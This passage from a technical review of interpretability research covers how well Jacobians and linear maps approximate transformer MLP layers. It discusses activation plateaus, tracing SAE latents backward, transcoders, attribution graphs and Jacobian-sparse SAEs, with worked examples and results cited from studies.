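On the short move, the activation function curves in opposite directions at neurons 1 and 3, so their errors partly cancel in the first output. On the long move, neuron 1's pre-activation goes from 1 to −1 and neuron 3's from 2 to 0. Both errors are now positive, so they add in the first output. The leading-error formula gives −0.216 for neuron 3, which is the right size but has the wrong sign. The long move is ten times as long as the short one, and its error is about 330 times as large.

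### Features that touch many neurons lightly

A feature often acts on many neurons at once, moving each only a little. The blog post *Some additional SAE thoughts* compares a feature that acts on one of 100 GELU neurons with a feature that acts equally on all of them.

Suppose every neuron starts at a pre-activation of zero. A feature of strength $a$, spread evenly over $n$ neurons, moves each of them by $a/\sqrt{n}$. Reading the output along the same direction gives

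$$\sqrt{n}\;\sigma\!\left(\frac{a}{\sqrt{n}}\right) \approx \frac{a}{2} + \frac{0.4\,a^2}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

The linear part does not depend on $n$, while the curved part shrinks as $n$ grows. At $a = 1$, the tangent map predicts an output of 0.5 for both one neuron and 100 neurons. The actual output is 0.841 for one neuron and 0.540 for 100 neurons together.

Making a widely spread feature $\sqrt{n}$ times stronger fully restores the nonlinearity. With 100 neurons and $a = 10$, the output is 8.41 against a linear prediction of 5, the same ratio as for the single neuron. For this reason, the post's author dropped an earlier objection that the near-linearity of such features suggested they could not be where an MLP does its main computation. A layer can support features this strong as long as few of them are active together.

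The signs of the weights also matter. If the feature raises half of the neurons and lowers the other half, the curvature cancels because $\mathrm{GELU}(z) - \mathrm{GELU}(-z) = z$, and the response along the feature's own direction is exactly $a/2$ at any strength. So a feature that the layer uses to compute something new has to push most of its neurons the same way.

The layer looks almost linear when one such feature varies by a modest amount, as may happen in tests on single SAE latents. A patch that changes hundreds of features together moves each neuron much further, so the layer may not be close to linear for the patch even if it is for each feature alone.

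### Tests on trained models

Few researchers have measured how the error of a transformer's Jacobian varies with the length of the move. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports this comparison for 46 randomly selected layer Jacobians. Each layer's input was moved by a vector from the model multiplied by a factor $\alpha$ between −0.5 and 0.5, and the layer's response was compared with the linear prediction. For $|\alpha|$ below 0.1, the error was consistently around 5%. This result does not give a safe distance for MLPs alone, because the layer includes attention and $\alpha$ measures the move relative to that vector rather than to the norm of the residual stream. The error of a Taylor approximation, relative to the change in output, should also shrink in proportion to the move, so a constant 5% would suggest that something else, such as rounding, contributes to it.

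*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) expresses linearization errors as a fraction of each layer's mean activation norm, so that they can be compared between layers. The paper also compares the subspaces spanned by the top singular vectors of 50 Jacobians per layer of Gemma-2-2B. Similar subspaces would be only indirect evidence of linearity, because the Jacobians could still stretch inputs by different amounts.

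*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) tests this in GPT-2 small, using the residual stream vector of the last token after the first layer. The experiment moved this vector in steps of 0.5 towards the vector from another text and recorded how far the output of the last layer moved. The slope of this distance departed from its initial value by more than 10% after 24 steps on average, a displacement of 12, or about 22% of the typical vector norm of about 56. Towards random points with the same mean and covariance as real activations, it took about 30 steps, or 27% of the norm.

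The average distance from a starting vector to its target was about 40, so a full patch moves the input more than three times as far as the point where the slope has clearly changed. Individual moves varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 9 steps for real targets and 12 for random ones. The test is also lenient, because the output can move away at a steady rate while the direction of its change turns, and the tangent map would get that turn wrong.

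### One linear map for all inputs

Each fixed map in Balogh's experiments approximates an MLP layer with the lowest average squared error over many inputs but, unlike a tangent map, need not be exact at any one of them. Balogh fitted each map by collecting the layer's inputs and outputs for 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and solving a least-squares problem with a small penalty on large weights.

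A fixed linear map can fit a neuron's output well and still give the wrong effect for a small change at almost every input. For a GELU neuron whose pre-activations follow a standard normal distribution, the best-fitting line is $0.5z + 0.28$, which explains 72% of the variance in the output. The line's slope equals the neuron's true slope only at $z = 0$. The true slope is about 1 at $z = 3$ and close to zero at $z = -3$.

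Balogh reports these increases in perplexity on held-out text from replacing one layer at a time.

| Model | Least affected layer tested | Increase | Most affected layer tested | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 8 | 1.6% | 23 | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 5 | 0.38% | 31 | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 | 8.6% | 2 | 117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 12 | 3.1% | 6 | 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 | 7.4% | 2 | 31.7% |
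| Pythia-2.8B | 10 | 1.9% | 0 | 513.2% |

Only five or six layers were tested in each of the three smaller Pythia models. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing any one of layers 7 to 15 degrades performance by less than 4%, and replacing a layer near either end degrades it more. Depth alone doesn't predict the degradation, because replacing layer 0 in GPT-2 Large degrades performance by only 1.8%. Balogh suspects the architecture is responsible, since Pythia runs attention and MLP layers in parallel and encodes token positions differently from GPT-2, but no experiment separates these from other possible causes.

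A small number of tokens are affected much more than the average. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median increase in a token's prediction loss is 0.003, but 5% of tokens have an increase above 0.45. Perplexity may also rise only slightly because the layer matters little to the model's predictions. As Balogh points out, the residual stream carries the input past the MLP, so a very nonlinear MLP with a small output still leaves the whole layer nearly linear.

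Replacing several layers with linear maps at once raises perplexity by more than the single-layer increases would suggest. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any one of layers 2 to 15 raises perplexity by 1.6% to 2.5%. Four increases of 2.5% would compound to about 10%, and twelve to about 34%. But replacing layers 10 to 13 together raised perplexity by 17.9% before any retraining, and replacing twelve middle layers raised it by 246%. The comparison is rough because these runs used different evaluation text from the single-layer tests. The four-layer replacement raised perplexity by 36.7% on fiction, so the maps, which were fit to Wikipedia text, evidently carry over poorly to other kinds of writing.

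### Plateaus and jumps across many layers

Errors that look small in one layer can become large when a change passes through a whole model. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Heimersheim and Mendel tested this by running GPT-2 small on ten-token pieces of web text. Early in the model, they rotated the last token's residual stream vector in a random direction, keeping its length fixed. They then measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token probability distributions with and without the rotation.

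The predictions barely changed until the activation had been rotated by about 40°, which at constant length displaces it by 68% of its norm. When Heimersheim and Mendel started instead from artificial vectors, drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations, the predictions changed immediately. They call the insensitive area around a real activation an activation plateau. Nonaka's thesis proposal, *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks* (2026), formally defines a plateau as the connected set of points around an activation whose outputs stay within a distance $r$ of the original output. Any continuous network has plateaus in this sense, even before training, so the empirical question is how large they are and where they end.

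Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked at what lies between two real activations. They used OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For two prompts with last-token activations $A$ and $B$ after the first layer, they inserted

$$A + \alpha (B - A)$$

at 50 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and measured how far the output of the last layer moved. One pair consisted of "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in". The output stayed close to its starting point, changed abruptly, then stayed close to its end point. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", at the end of another sentence, the change was nearly linear. Janiak and colleagues interpret the flat parts as stable regions, each of which holds activations with similar meanings and similar next-token predictions.

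Janiak and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts. The maximum slope was higher in larger models and increased during training, while the curves of untrained models were close to straight lines. The models therefore learn these jumps, and on this evidence the jumps are a bigger problem for linearization in larger models. The researchers saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma. They also report that stable regions appear much larger than the linear pieces of ReLU networks, though their evidence for this is indirect.

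More recent work on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters also found jumps, but its evidence on the flat areas is mixed. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, moved activations of Llama, OLMo and Qwen models around circles of constant norm and measured how fast the output of a block of layers changed. The output changed slowly near a natural activation and fastest about 90° away. On circles through two natural activations, they found a fast zone, or barrier, between the two, while pairs of synthetic activations usually shared one slow zone. The height of the barrier separated natural from synthetic pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996. (AUROC is the probability that a random natural pair scores higher than a random synthetic one.) The speed at a single activation, however, didn't separate natural from synthetic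 vectors. That differs from the GPT-2 result, in which only real activations had clear plateaus, although the two experiments used different models and measures.

### Synthetic activations made from SAE latents

If an activation were just a sum of independent SAE latents, replacing its latents with others of the same kind should give a vector that the model processes like a real activation. Giglemiani and colleagues tested this with two kinds of artificial activation. To make the simple mixtures, they replaced every active latent in a real activation with another that is active about equally often. For the structured mixtures, they also preserved how strongly the original latents' directions overlapped with that of the strongest latent.

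As targets, the structured mixtures worked nearly as well as real activations. When an activation was moved towards a structured mixture, the final-layer output changed fastest after 43.5 steps on average, compared with 41.1 steps for real activations, 49.6 for simple mixtures and 52.5 for random points. Structured mixtures worked less well as starting points. Giglemiani and colleagues moved each kind of activation towards random points and counted the steps until the output had moved by 20. Real activations took the most steps, structured mixtures took no more than random points, and simple mixtures took the fewest. Errors in the SAE's reconstruction explained little of the difference.

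The model may respond more steeply at an activation rebuilt from edited SAE latents than at a real one. A derivative taken at the rebuilt activation can therefore be correct there but poorly describe the model's response near the original activation.

### Why a derivative on a plateau fails

A simple curve shows the size of the problem. Suppose that an output follows

$$s(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(t - 0.5)}}$$

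as an activation moves from its old value at $t = 0$ to a new one at $t = 1$. The output rises by 0.987 in total, nearly all of it in the middle. The slope at $t = 0$ is 0.066, so the tangent map predicts a rise of 0.066 for the full move, about a fifteenth of the true value. Adding the second-order term raises the prediction only to 0.39. A tangent taken at the midpoint errs the other way. There the slope is 2.5, so the predicted rise over the remaining half is 1.25, and the true rise is 0.49.

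The derivative at $t = 0$ is still correct for a small step, but it gives almost no information about where the jump is or how high it goes. Real plateaus aren't perfectly flat. Giglemiani and colleagues found that, before the jump, the distance moved by the final-layer output increases linearly, with a slope that varies with direction.

Those initial slopes may also rank directions in the wrong order. Giglemiani and colleagues infer from the shape of the curves that moves towards simple SAE mixtures start more steeply than the others. Yet these moves reach their steepest change an average of 8.5 steps later than moves towards real activations. A method that scores directions by their derivative would therefore rank the simple mixtures higher, even though a medium-sized move towards a real activation is more likely to reach the jump.

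### How MLP layers build the jumps

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, traced the jumps in GPT-2 Large to the MLP layers. They interpolated between two prompts while holding either the attention outputs or the MLP outputs at their average over the path. Fixing the attention outputs left the plateaus in place, but fixing the MLP outputs removed them and made the response smooth. The plateaus also got flatter and the jumps sharper when more layers lay between the change and the measurement.

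Shinkle and Heimersheim then computed the Jacobian of every MLP layer along the path. Its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) spiked at the boundary between plateaus. They say that these sensitivities roughly multiply from layer to layer. For example, if each layer scaled small differences by a factor of 0.95 on a plateau and 1.1 at a boundary, the factors after 35 layers would be about 0.17 and 28. Mild nonlinearity in each layer would then make the model as a whole far from linear.

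Shinkle and Heimersheim also counted how many neurons changed sign per unit of distance the MLP's input moved. The count rose moderately at the boundary, which connects the jumps to the bends in individual neurons' activation functions. However, the Jacobian's norm covers every input direction, including many that the path never takes. Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest that multiplying the Jacobian by the direction of each step would give a better measure.

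### Error correction or something simpler

Many researchers suspect that models represent more features than a vector has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features then cannot all be perpendicular, so each active feature slightly activates others. A network that computes with such features needs to remove this interference, or it would build up from layer to layer. Heimersheim and Mendel explain plateaus as a result of this removal. In their account, a random displacement spreads over thousands of features and changes each by less than some threshold, so the later layers remove it. A displacement along a few features passes the threshold at a smaller size.

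Some evidence shows later layers undoing a change. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) adds a vector to the residual stream and tracks the difference between the altered and unaltered runs. The component of this difference along the added vector decays exponentially over later layers. The residual stream carries the added vector forward, so the decay requires later layers to write outputs that cancel it. Finlayson and colleagues see a related effect in synthetic activations. Many layers initially shrink these vectors but lengthen natural ones, and the difference fades as the synthetic vectors pass through more layers. To shrink a vector, a layer's output must point against it, which would rarely happen by chance in so many dimensions.

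Part of the plateau may still come from how researchers measure it. Giglemiani and colleagues obtained a step-like KL curve even when they moved the activation after the last layer, where only the final projection and the softmax remain. The KL divergence starts with zero slope regardless of the model, so it exaggerates flatness around the starting point. Results based on distances between activations, such as those of Janiak and colleagues, don't have this problem.

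Normalization might also explain the flat-steep-flat curve. On a straight line between two vectors of equal length, the intermediate vectors are shorter, and their direction changes fastest halfway. If the two vectors are at right angles, the direction changes twice as fast at the midpoint as at the ends, so normalization alone would produce a mild version of the curve. But Heimersheim and Mendel still found plateaus when they rotated activations at constant length, which removes this effect at the point of intervention. Finlayson and colleagues noticed a second effect, which applies to very long displacements. In models that normalize each layer's output, once an activation is long enough, lengthening it further in the same direction hardly changes the vector that a layer adds to it.

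Shinkle and Heimersheim repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm and got almost the same curves. Plateaus therefore don't require normalization, but it may help produce them in models that have it. The LayerNorm-free model started as an ordinary GPT-2, and later training may have changed its MLP layers to compensate for the missing normalization. In the ordinary model, the norm of the residual stream shrinks near the boundary, which makes LayerNorm more sensitive where the jump occurs.

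Heimersheim also allows that the original results may show little more than that GPT-2 behaves strangely on unusual activations. Questions about the baseline have already weakened Heimersheim and Mendel's report of "sensitive directions", in which moving towards another real activation changed the predictions sooner than moving in a random direction. Random directions that ignore the covariance of real activations have much less effect than directions that respect it, so using them as a baseline makes almost any other direction look unusually sensitive. Heimersheim later wrote that even with matched covariance, baseline effects found in a follow-up with Lee might explain much of the gap. The same doubt may apply to the difference between 41 and 52 steps in Giglemiani and colleagues' data, which uses a similar baseline.

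In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) built directions for concepts such as wealth and gender by subtracting average activations for contrasting prompts. They rotated an early activation towards one concept, another, or a mixture, and recorded the angle at which the response near the end of the model passed a threshold. If the model reacts to an overall quadratic measure of the displacement, these angles fit an ellipse, which has an exponent $p$ of 2. If each feature has its own threshold, the activation has to rotate further towards a mixture than towards a single concept, and $p$ is greater than 2.

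Across six models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, the concept directions gave an exponent $p$ of about 2.3. SAE latents, tested in Gemma-2-9B, gave smaller values that were still above 2. Random directions and principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) gave about 2. Covariance alone is an unlikely explanation, because the controls included averages of differences between unrelated activations, built in the same way as the concept directions but without a shared concept. For two equally sensitive directions, the sine of the angle needed for an even mixture is larger than for a pure direction by a factor of $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$, which is 1.046 when $p = 2.3$, so the tolerable shift toward a mixture of two concepts is only about 5% larger than toward either concept alone.

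## Tracing a feature backwards through an MLP

For small steps, the Jacobian of an MLP layer shows what in the layer's input makes a later feature stronger. Suppose we have trained an SAE on the layer's output $y$. The strength of latent $i$ is

$$f_i(y) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot y + b_i),$$

where the encoder vector $e_i$ is the direction the latent reads. At a token where the MLP's input is $x$, the matching direction in the input is the vector-Jacobian product

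$$v = J(x)^{\top} e_i.$$

A small step $\delta$ in the input changes the latent's score, $e_i \cdot y$, by about $v \cdot \delta$. The score may depend on a thousand neurons, and $v$ combines their effects into one direction.

### From the MLP back to the tokens

The residual stream is a sum, so the dot product of $v$ with each part of it estimates that part's contribution to the score. In the three-neuron example, a latent that reads the first output has $v = (2.169, -1.085)$, the first row of the Jacobian. Suppose the token's embedding supplied $(1, 0)$ of the input and an attention head supplied $(0, -1)$. Their estimated contributions are 2.169 and 1.085, which sum to 3.254. The true score is 2.796, and the difference is the constant term of the tangent map. Removing the head's output would lower the score by 1.113, close to its estimated contribution, and removing the embedding would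 lower it by 1.954.

The trace can continue into earlier layers:

1. If a normalization precedes the MLP, multiply $v$ by the transpose of its Jacobian. Freezing the scale factor instead means dividing by $r$ and applying the learned scales.
2. To follow a head that moves information from token $j$ to token $i$, keep its attention pattern fixed and compute $A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)^{\top} v$. This is the direction that matters at token $j$, before the attention layer's own normalization.
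3. If the path passes through another MLP, multiply by the transpose of that layer's Jacobian, taken at the token where the path crosses it.
4. At the bottom of the model, take the dot product with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The resulting list, called a de-embedding, ranks tokens by how strongly they should activate the latent along this path.

The trace can also stop at an earlier SAE, where the dot product of the traced-back vector with each decoder direction $d_k$ gives the connection between latent $k$ and the latent being traced. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, and each MLP on a path adds linearization error.

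### Starting from the logits

*Observable Propagation* (Dunefsky and Cohan, 2023) applies the same procedure to a model's output. It starts from an "observable", a fixed weighted sum of logits such as the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he", and carries it backwards along a chosen path.

A gradient taken where the MLP's output has saturated may be tiny or point the wrong way. Dunefsky and Cohan therefore look for one input where the observable is negative and another where it is positive, then take the gradient at a point between them where the observable is zero. This avoids the saturated regions, but the chosen point may not resemble any activation the model produces, and it may lie on a jump in the observable's value.

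They treat normalization as nearly harmless. For a random direction in $d$ dimensions, they prove that differentiating through LayerNorm turns it by an expected angle of less than

$$2\arccos\sqrt{1 - \tfrac{1}{d-1}},$$

which is about 2.5° in the 2,048 dimensions of their test model, GPT-Neo-1.3B. The angles they measured on three tasks were between 2° and 4°. The proof assumes a random direction, so it may not hold for one that lies largely along the residual stream vector.

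Dunefsky and Cohan's occupation experiment tests how well a traced direction predicts a large change. The observable was the sum of the logits of "nurse", "teacher" and "secretary" minus the sum for "programmer", "engineer" and "doctor". It averaged −2.95 on prompts with male names and 5.01 on prompts with female names. They traced it back to the name token before layer 6, then shifted each male-name activation along the traced direction until it matched its female-name partner in that direction. If the output depended linearly on this direction alone, the average would have risen to 5.01. It rose only to −0.55, about 30% of the way. Doubling the shift raised it to 4.88, so the second half of the shift had more than twice the effect of the first. Other directions probably carry gender information too, which could explain the initial shortfall, but a linear response would have risen equally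 over the two halves.

### Case studies in two small models

In January 2024, four researchers used linearized tracing to explain five SAE latents in GELU-1L and GELU-2L, research models with one and two layers. Each has a 512-dimensional residual stream and 1,024 neurons per MLP. They picked the latents informally and reported every one they began to study.

One latent in GELU-1L seemed to respond to the token `('`, which often opens a list of strings in code. The de-embedding ranked this token first but also gave a high score to the Hindi character ह. When the researchers put that character in a prompt, the latent activated, though less strongly. They hadn't seen this response in the texts that activated the latent most.

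Another latent responded to "is" in texts about religion and politics. Its trace had two understandable parts. The token's own embedding supplied "is", and one attention head supplied the context. The head's highest-scoring tokens included "mythology", "soul" and "Divine".

The trace was less reliable for a latent that responds to "it is" after punctuation. One head correctly supplied "it", but the top tokens for another were fragments such as "stitial" and "undes". The fragments were partly right, since "undes it is" activated the latent at 1.63, compared with 1.39 for "then it is". The full stop ranked only 9,097th for the second head, although putting one before "It is" raised the activation from 1.82 to 1.90.

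The trace clearly understated the role of attention for a latent that responds to `'t`, as in "doesn't". In the trace of one example, attention to tokens other than the start marker contributed only 0.34 to the score, but replacing the attention output with one from a prompt where the latent was inactive changed the activation by 1.12. The replacement includes the MLP's nonlinear response, which the trace leaves out.

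In GELU-2L, the team traced a latent that responds to the opening quotation mark of a value in a Python dictionary. The highest-scoring tokens on the direct path to the second MLP, which included "VERY", made little sense. When the team gradually replaced the quotation mark's embedding with that of "VERY" on this path alone, the latent's activation rose at first, then levelled off and fell. The derivative correctly predicted the effect of a small step towards "VERY" but not that of the full replacement, and a model only receives whole tokens. The connections to first-layer latents were also dense, and 512 of them had scores more than two standard deviations from the mean.

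### The direction changes from token to token

A trace taken at one token may not hold at another. To measure how much the direction changes, the team traced the `'t` latent at the end of "The quick brown fox doesn't" and compared the resulting direction with those from versions of the sentence that end differently.

| Last word | Cosine similarity, normalization frozen | Cosine similarity, normalization differentiated |
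|---|---|---|
| testing | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| test | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| eat | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| will | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| dont | 0.96 | 0.82 |

The words are listed from the latent's lowest score to its highest, so the direction was most stable where the latent was most active. The dictionary latent behaved similarly. The average cosine similarity between two traced directions was 0.70 among the 24 highest-scoring examples, 0.31 among the 24 lowest-scoring examples, and 0.11 for pairs with one from each group.

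The size of the response also varies with the input. Adding one traced direction to the MLP's input raised the `'t` latent's score by 2.9 at "testing" and 6.1 at "dont", whereas a linear layer would have given the same increase at both. A trace from a strongly activating example can therefore help explain why a latent is active there, but it poorly predicts what would activate the latent elsewhere.

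The gap between the table's two columns shows that normalization can turn a direction substantially. In a small model, one token's embedding can make up much of the residual stream, and a latent that detects the token reads roughly along that embedding. LayerNorm's derivative then removes the part of the direction that detects the token. The researchers recommended freezing normalization for this reason, but comparison with ablation (setting one component's output to zero) gave mixed support. Freezing improved agreement for two of the five latents, worsened it for two, and made little difference for the fifth. For the "it is" latent, it eliminated the agreement. Differentiating through normalization is also unsuitable for dividing a score among the parts of the residual stream because their contributions add up to about zero, as in the RMSNorm example.

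### Transcoders separate weights from activations

The trouble with tracing between SAE latents is that the slopes $\sigma'(z)$ sit between the earlier latent and the later one. Finding that a latent for Polish surnames drives a later latent on one input doesn't show whether it does so on others, or whether English surnames would have the same effect. Farnik and colleagues' Jacobian SAEs keep the original MLP and train for sparse connections through it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, who had all worked on the case studies, instead replace the MLP with a transcoder, a wider and sparser MLP:

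$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

In this formula $z$ holds the activations of the transcoder's hidden units, which they call features. Training minimizes

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \|z(x)\|_1,$$

so the transcoder learns to imitate the MLP's output while keeping few features active.

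Feature $i$ adds $z_i(x)\,d_i$ to the residual stream, where $d_i$ is its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. A feature $j$ in a later transcoder reads the stream with its encoder vector $e_j$. The direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ at the same token is therefore

$$\underbrace{z_i(x)}_{\text{depends on the input}}\;\underbrace{(d_i \cdot e_j)}_{\text{fixed by the weights}}.$$

No slope of the original MLP appears. The remaining nonlinearity decides how active feature $i$ is and whether feature $j$ passes its own threshold. A normalization in front of the later layer multiplies all contributions at that token by a common factor (and its learned scales can be absorbed into $e_j$). For a path through an attention head from token $s$ to token $t$, the contribution is

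$$z_i(x_s)\;A_{ts}\;\big(d_i^{\top}(W_O W_V)^{\top} e_j\big),$$

where the bracket is again fixed.

The same separation makes de-embeddings independent of the input. For one feature in GPT-2 small's first transcoder, the top tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggested that the feature responds to Polish and similar surnames.

A fixed weight between two features shows only that one could affect the other. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that many of the largest weights joined features with no obvious relation. Millions of features share one residual stream, so two features can be joined by a large weight without ever being active on the same text. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together gave more interpretable lists of connections. This method requires data as well as the weights, and it may hide connections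 through which one feature suppresses another.

Transcoder features seem about as interpretable as SAE latents. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 of each from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which, and judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE latents interpretable. In models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders matched or beat SAEs in the trade-off between sparsity and the model's prediction loss. The comparison may favour transcoders, because the team tuned the learning rate only for them.

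### Attribution graphs for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues use transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which show how features lead from a prompt to one output token. They train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They tested the largest version by replacing all the MLPs of an 18-layer model, using prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. The most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of these prompts.

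Ameisen and colleagues remove the mismatch for a single prompt by building a local replacement model. They fix the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their values from the original run. They also add an error term at every layer and token, equal to the MLP's true output minus the transcoder's reconstruction. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, for ordinary transcoders, that the resulting model behaves like the original only on that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it.

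With one transcoder per layer, the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\; e_t^{\top}\,\tilde{J}\,d_s,$$

as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also writes it in different notation. Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, and $\tilde{J}$ is the Jacobian of the residual stream from source to target with attention patterns, normalization denominators and MLP outputs held constant. A cross-layer feature has one such term for each layer it writes to before the target, and the edge is their sum. $\tilde{J}$ includes only residual connections and attention heads. Any influence through an MLP passes through other features, which have edges of their own.

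In the graph, a feature's incoming edges sum exactly to its pre-activation. Freezing the gates of the original MLPs also gives a linear map for one prompt, but it doesn't provide sparse features to trace.

The exact match on the prompt is not evidence that the transcoder is good, because a transcoder that always output zero would also match, with the error terms supplying every MLP output. In the graph, error terms are nodes with outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one ends there. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused an obfuscated request for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the obfuscated words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what led to the refusal.

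### How well the graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues use a replacement score to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. In one example, it was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. A more lenient score, the share of the input to important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes, was nearly the same for both (0.80 and 0.78).

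Neither score tests whether the original model uses the same mechanism, so Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the original model and compared the effects on later features with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72. They also made the same changes in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized mean squared error of about 0.4. The errors grew over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. The researchers suspect this is because the normalization denominators are frozen and don't adjust when a change increases the residual stream's norm.

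Larger dictionaries reconstructed the MLP outputs better, but their predictions of these effects were slightly worse in direction and much worse in size. Reconstruction error is therefore a poor substitute for an intervention test. For example, *DifFRACT* (2026) reports that transcoders in the image model FLUX.1[schnell] matched or modestly beat SAEs on reconstruction error at equal sparsity in all six configurations. This result doesn't show that graphs built from the transcoders predict the effects of interventions on the image model.

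Better transcoders would not recover the information lost by freezing the attention patterns. For example, in one multiple-choice question that Ameisen and colleagues studied, the graph traced the answer "B" to the label of the correct option but didn't show how the model identified that option as correct.

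## Training features so that the MLP's Jacobian is sparse

Transcoders make an MLP layer easier to trace by replacing it. Another approach keeps the original layer and looks for better features on either side of it, so that each output feature depends on only a few input features. If $d_j$ is the direction of input feature $j$ and $e_i$ is the direction that output feature $i$ reads, the dependence of $i$ on $j$ at an input $x$ is

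$$e_i^{\top} J(x)\, d_j .$$

The model determines the MLP's Jacobian $J(x)$, but researchers can choose the feature directions used to express it. A good choice makes most of the matrix entries zero, which leaves only a few connections to check for each output feature.

### One basis for many inputs

For a single input, the singular value decomposition gives input directions (the columns of $V$) and output directions (the columns of $U$) in which the Jacobian is the diagonal matrix $S$, so each output feature depends on exactly one input feature. In the three-neuron example, both sets of directions are about $(0.858, -0.513)$ and $(0.513, 0.858)$. The matrices below show the Jacobian in these directions at the original input, $(1, -1)$ (left), and at $(-1, 1)$ (right).

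$$\begin{pmatrix} 2.82 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.35 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.06 & -0.47 \\ -0.47 & 0.77 \end{pmatrix}$$

At the second input, each output feature depends on both input features again. The hard part is finding directions that keep the Jacobian sparse across many inputs.

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tried to find one such basis for each layer. They first express the activations in their principal components, drop the directions that hardly vary, and rescale the rest to equal variance. They then stack the Jacobians from all data points into one tall matrix and use its right singular vectors as the new basis. This orders the directions by their average squared effect on the next layer, so they can also drop directions with no effect. The procedure starts at the last layer and works backwards, because each Jacobian uses the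 next layer's new basis.

This worked fairly well in toy models. In small image classifiers, 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to preserve good performance, and the new basis always needed fewer connections than principal components did. In a transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113, the new basis needed fewer connections across the attention layer in all five training runs, but across the MLP in only three.

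The results on language models were weak. In GPT-2 small, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80% to 95% of the connections before the loss rose by 0.1, which they consider a relatively large increase. Principal components did almost as well. The remaining connections were still too dense to read, and the features were no easier to interpret than principal components. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that their method failed because it allows no more features than the layer has dimensions. (A Jacobian can also help in training SAEs without making connections sparse: Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, use one to remove directions with little effect on the model's output before they train an SAE.)

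### Fitting a sparse map between existing SAE latents

SAEs allow many more latents than dimensions. Given one SAE before the MLP and another after it, with latent activations $s_x$ and $s_y$, the simplest way to connect them is to fit a matrix $W$ that minimizes

$$\|s_y - W s_x\|^2 + \alpha \sum_{ij} |W_{ij}|$$

over many tokens. The second term pushes most weights towards zero. In layer 1 of Pythia-70M, a fit of this kind expressed one output latent as

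$$0.26\,s_{\text{former}} + 0.23\,s_{\text{old}} + 0.10\,s_{\text{young}},$$

where each term is an input latent that responds to the word in its subscript. The output latent was active on all three words, and about half as strongly on "young" as on the others. For most latents in that model, a linear fit was nearly as accurate as a small MLP trained on the same task. Many of the exceptions were latents with very large activations on the first tokens of a text or on its first full stop or line break.

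The weights in such a fit describe correlations. If two input latents usually occur together, the fit can put weight on one even if the MLP uses only the other. The fit also can't change the latents, so it finds sparse connections only if the latents of the two SAEs are already sparsely connected.

### How Jacobian SAEs work

Farnik and colleagues train the two SAEs together, directly penalize the connections between them, and call the result Jacobian SAEs. Both SAEs use the TopK activation function, which keeps the $k$ largest latents at each token and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 32$, each token has at most 32 active latents on each side of the MLP.

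To describe the MLP in terms of these latents, they chain four steps into one function:

$$f_s = \mathrm{Enc}_y \circ \mathrm{MLP} \circ \mathrm{Dec}_x \circ \mathrm{TopK}.$$

Reading from the right, TopK selects the input latents, the first SAE's decoder turns them into a vector, the MLP processes it, and the second SAE's encoder turns the result into output latents. The Jacobian of $f_s$ has one entry for each pair of an input and an output latent. Farnik and colleagues minimize

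$$\mathrm{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) + \mathrm{MSE}(y, \hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2} \sum_{ij} \left| \frac{\partial s_{y,i}}{\partial s_{x,j}} \right| .$$

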